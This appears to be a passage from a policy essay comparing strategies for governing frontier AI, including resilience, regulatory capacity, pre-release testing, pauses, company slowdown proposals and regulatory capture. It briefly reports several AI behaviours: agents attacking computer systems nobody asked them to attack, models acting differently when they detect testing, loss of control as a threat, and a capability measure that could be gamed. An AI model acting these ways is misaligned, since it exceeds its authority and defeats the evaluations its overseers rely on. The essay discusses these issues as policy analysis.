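METR's figures are consistent with this view, because a model can improve quickly while most organisations adopt it slowly. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

The case for resilience also holds if progress is fast. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, and thinks countries should maximize the benefit left after subtracting the damage. Suppose one country gains 100 from AI and loses 50 to accidents,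 while a slower adopter gains 80 and loses 10. The slower country ends up ahead, 70 to 50. By this reasoning, even a government that cares only about beating its rivals has a reason to be careful.

Resilience is much less useful against a harm that destroys the means of recovery, such as a successful coup or a nuclear war. Jackson is mainly concerned with much less severe accidents. Resilience also takes time to build, and hospitals and water utilities may not have much time now that AI models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

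### Preparing for several dangers at once

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company with a new model that could do the work of a million excellent programmers. The testimony, which drew on RAND's research, described five problems that AGI could create:

- The first country to get it might gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that no enemy could withstand.
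- It might shift the balance of power between countries, for example by making hidden forces easier to find.
- It might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
- It might escape its makers' control and act on its own.
- The race to build it might start a conflict.

Nobody knows which of these problems will come first, and solving one can make another worse. A government that rushed to build the decisive weapon, for example, would give its rivals more reason to attack. Mitre recommends that officials take three steps that would be useful in many situations: learn what current AI can do, experiment with military uses, and plan for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

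Winter and Bullock think that AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody can yet predict its dangers well enough to write detailed rules. Governments would need years to hire experts and learn how to regulate AI, so they want governments to start now but hold off on restrictive rules.

Most of the proposed measures would cost companies little. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government. An abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Employees who revealed a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models, help protect them from theft, and let agencies update legal definitions without waiting for a new law.

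Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on this because they think the stakes justify even a 95 per cent chance of waste. That argument could justify nearly any project with a small chance of helping. Money also may not be enough, since AI companies can pay experts many times what governments do.

A stronger regulator might also use its abilities too eagerly or against the wrong people. Winter and Bullock would have elected officials supervise it, and they deliberately do not propose wider emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of how a government can abuse powers it might need in a real emergency.

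### When preparation is better than early rules

Preparation is useful only if the government gets a warning and acts in time. Suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, and rules that cost 10 would prevent it. The government could instead spend 1 on capacity, such as expert staff and reporting systems, and adopt the same rules only if it got a warning. If the harm is coming, the government gets a warning in time with probability w.

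Doing nothing costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, while adopting the rules now costs 10. Capacity costs 1, plus either the rules or the harm if the danger turns out to be real:

1 + 0.05 × [10w + 100(1 − w)] = 6 − 4.5w.

Capacity is therefore better than doing nothing if w is greater than 0.22, and better than rules now for any value of w. But if the chance of harm is 20 per cent, doing nothing costs 20 and capacity costs 21 − 18w. Rules now still cost 10, so capacity is better than them only if w is greater than 0.61.

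| Chance of harm | Do nothing | Rules now | Capacity, w = 0.3 | Capacity, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 4.65 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 30.2 | 12.2 |

People who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about policy because they expect different amounts of warning. Secrecy, rapid progress and officials' reluctance to believe exponential trends all reduce warning. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, even though the evidence was public. Greater government capacity can increase warning, because trained inspectors are more likely to notice a danger.

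The calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the chance of harm is 5 per cent and w is 0.8, but the government also gets a convincing warning 30 per cent of the time when no harm is coming. Unnecessary rules then add 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.85 to the cost of capacity, bringing the total to 5.25, which is slightly worse than doing nothing.

Governments may also misuse their new powers. If capacity added one percentage point to the chance of an abuse as bad as the original harm, the expected loss from having it would double from 1 to 2. Rules can also fail. If they prevented the harm only half the time, then at a 20 per cent chance of harm, the expected loss from adopting rules now would be 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20, no better than doing nothing. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

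### Binding rules now

Until recently, Amodei favoured something close to Winter and Bullock's strategy. Anthropic supported laws requiring AI companies to publish their safety procedures, because it feared that stricter rules would miss the real dangers. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the warning had come, citing the software flaws Mythos had found.

He takes aircraft regulation as his template. Independent testers would examine every model trained with above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Testing before release can prevent harms that a court could only punish afterwards. It also stops a careless company from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests.

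Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes what makes an aircraft safe, but no comparable test exists for AI. Models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. A fixed compute threshold could go out of date as training becomes more efficient. And the power to block a model would belong to a government that, according to one federal judge, had already punished Anthropic for criticising it. Amodei recognises this danger and wants protections against political favouritism.

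Governments could also introduce binding rules in stages. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that governments first require companies to notify them before a very large training run, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval. An international agency could later inspect countries' regulatory systems, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

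This would give countries a reason to join and give officials practice before they had to make difficult decisions. But it relies on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient ways to train models.

### Precaution and a halt

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until those who want to do it prove it is safe. Nobody can prove this about AI far more capable than people. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban such AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The EU uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

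The case for a halt is that humanity could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone. If the danger is large and a warning is unlikely, the calculation above also favours acting early. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so giving it up could be catastrophic too. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a temporary halt, which would only delay most of the benefits, though people could still die in the meantime.

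A halt would also need other countries to join. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

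Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn from them how dangerous AI behaves. He thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei is arguing for slowing down, but supporters of a halt can use the same argument.

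Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed even a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". The two governments' talk of joint guardrails in November was friendlier but included no commitment to slow down.

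### Lessons from earlier technologies

Some attempts to regulate technology in advance soon became outdated. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to address home copying of music, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for a leading model. That figure understates the model's full cost because it leaves out earlier research, but it still shows how quickly a fixed threshold can stop being useful.

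Other attempts have succeeded. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. The ban was fairly easy to accept because armies had plenty of other weapons. They would have to give up much more under a ban on AI that seemed likely to bring them victory.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging example for binding rules. Governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer before scientists had fully established what caused the hole over Antarctica. The first limits were too weak, but the treaty required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals. Industry's ability to develop substitutes helped.

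Biology provides perhaps the best example of a successful pause. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on safety precautions. American authorities developed these into guidelines, then relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. But the halt lasted less than a year and involved few laboratories and little money compared with AI today.

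The early internet is the usual example of a technology that did well when governments left it alone. It brought enormous benefits, but it also let companies build up the trade in personal data that now helps governments track people without a warrant.

The failures suggest that governments should avoid tying a law to one device or number. The ozone treaty shows that they can make binding rules before the evidence is complete if they also plan to revise them. But these few cases cannot establish which policy is best, and people tend to forget precautions that worked, because the disaster never happened.

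### The companies' plans to slow down

The leading AI companies now say they want to control the pace of progress. In September Amodei called for independent evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He was worried about recursive self-improvement and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the general idea, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, though Musk did not endorse any particular policy.

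On 30 November Amodei proposed a law, and OpenAI published its own plan a few hours later. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would let governments decide, while OpenAI describes standards shared among laboratories.

| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor, and safety thresholds | Changing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
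| Evidence required | Risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside companies | Proof of adequate safeguards before passing each threshold |
| Enforcement | Power to block training or release | Not specified |

The waiting period would limit how often AI could improve itself. If developers had to wait 60 days before using each new model to help build the next, they could take at most six steps a year, and with a 90-day wait they could take four. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26. These waits wouldn't limit the size of each step, and people could continue the research with older models in the meantime.

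Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This suggests that even a short delay can be useful, though the number doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes measuring capability mainly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. A lower score is better. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic added on 4 December that the measure would be easy to game. A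 company could keep its score within a limit while improving the model in ways the score does not capture.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories were following similar standards. Shared limits could solve this problem, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

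### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies a regulator is supposed to control shape its rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only companies with many lawyers could comply, so the leading companies would write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei does not explain how to control the officials who would enforce the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

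The leading companies could benefit. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% at a company with revenue of $200 million. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could also preserve the current leaders' advantage. Amodei says that coordination would let companies do safety work without sacrificing their commercial position, but this does not address the concerns of a company trying to overtake the leaders.

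A company seeking protection would usually oppose two parts of Amodei's plan. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with the new rules to shield companies from lawsuits. The waiting period would also apply to the models that advance the frontier, so it would affect the leading companies first.

Capture could still happen later through weak enforcement. Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits will be effective, since a company could technically comply while hiding important information. To guard against capture, the law could exempt small developers and bar companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators.

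### The Manchester Compact and public opinion

Britain hopes to start with international principles. On the day that Amodei and OpenAI published their plans, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that Britain would pursue the compact as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September.

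The compact could help establish a norm, and the G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the declaration at the last military AI summit. But broad principles would not give inspectors power. If METR's trend continues, the length of the tasks AI can complete will also have grown about tenfold by the end of 2027. Britain could reduce this risk by preparing its own law during the negotiations.

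Politicians who want to act early have some public support. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, cites an earlier poll in which 26 per cent of voters felt positive about AI and 46 per cent felt negative.

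Concern about AI does not necessarily decide votes. McGuire notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the country's most important problems, but he expects it to be the main issue in the 2028 presidential election as its effects become more personal. He thinks neither today's near-absence of federal regulation nor a drastic pause could survive politically.

International agreement may be harder to reach because attitudes differ between regions. A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Questions about whether AI is moving too fast also don't mention the downsides of slowing it. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept later medical advances, or a greater chance that another country takes the lead, in return for more time to make AI safe.
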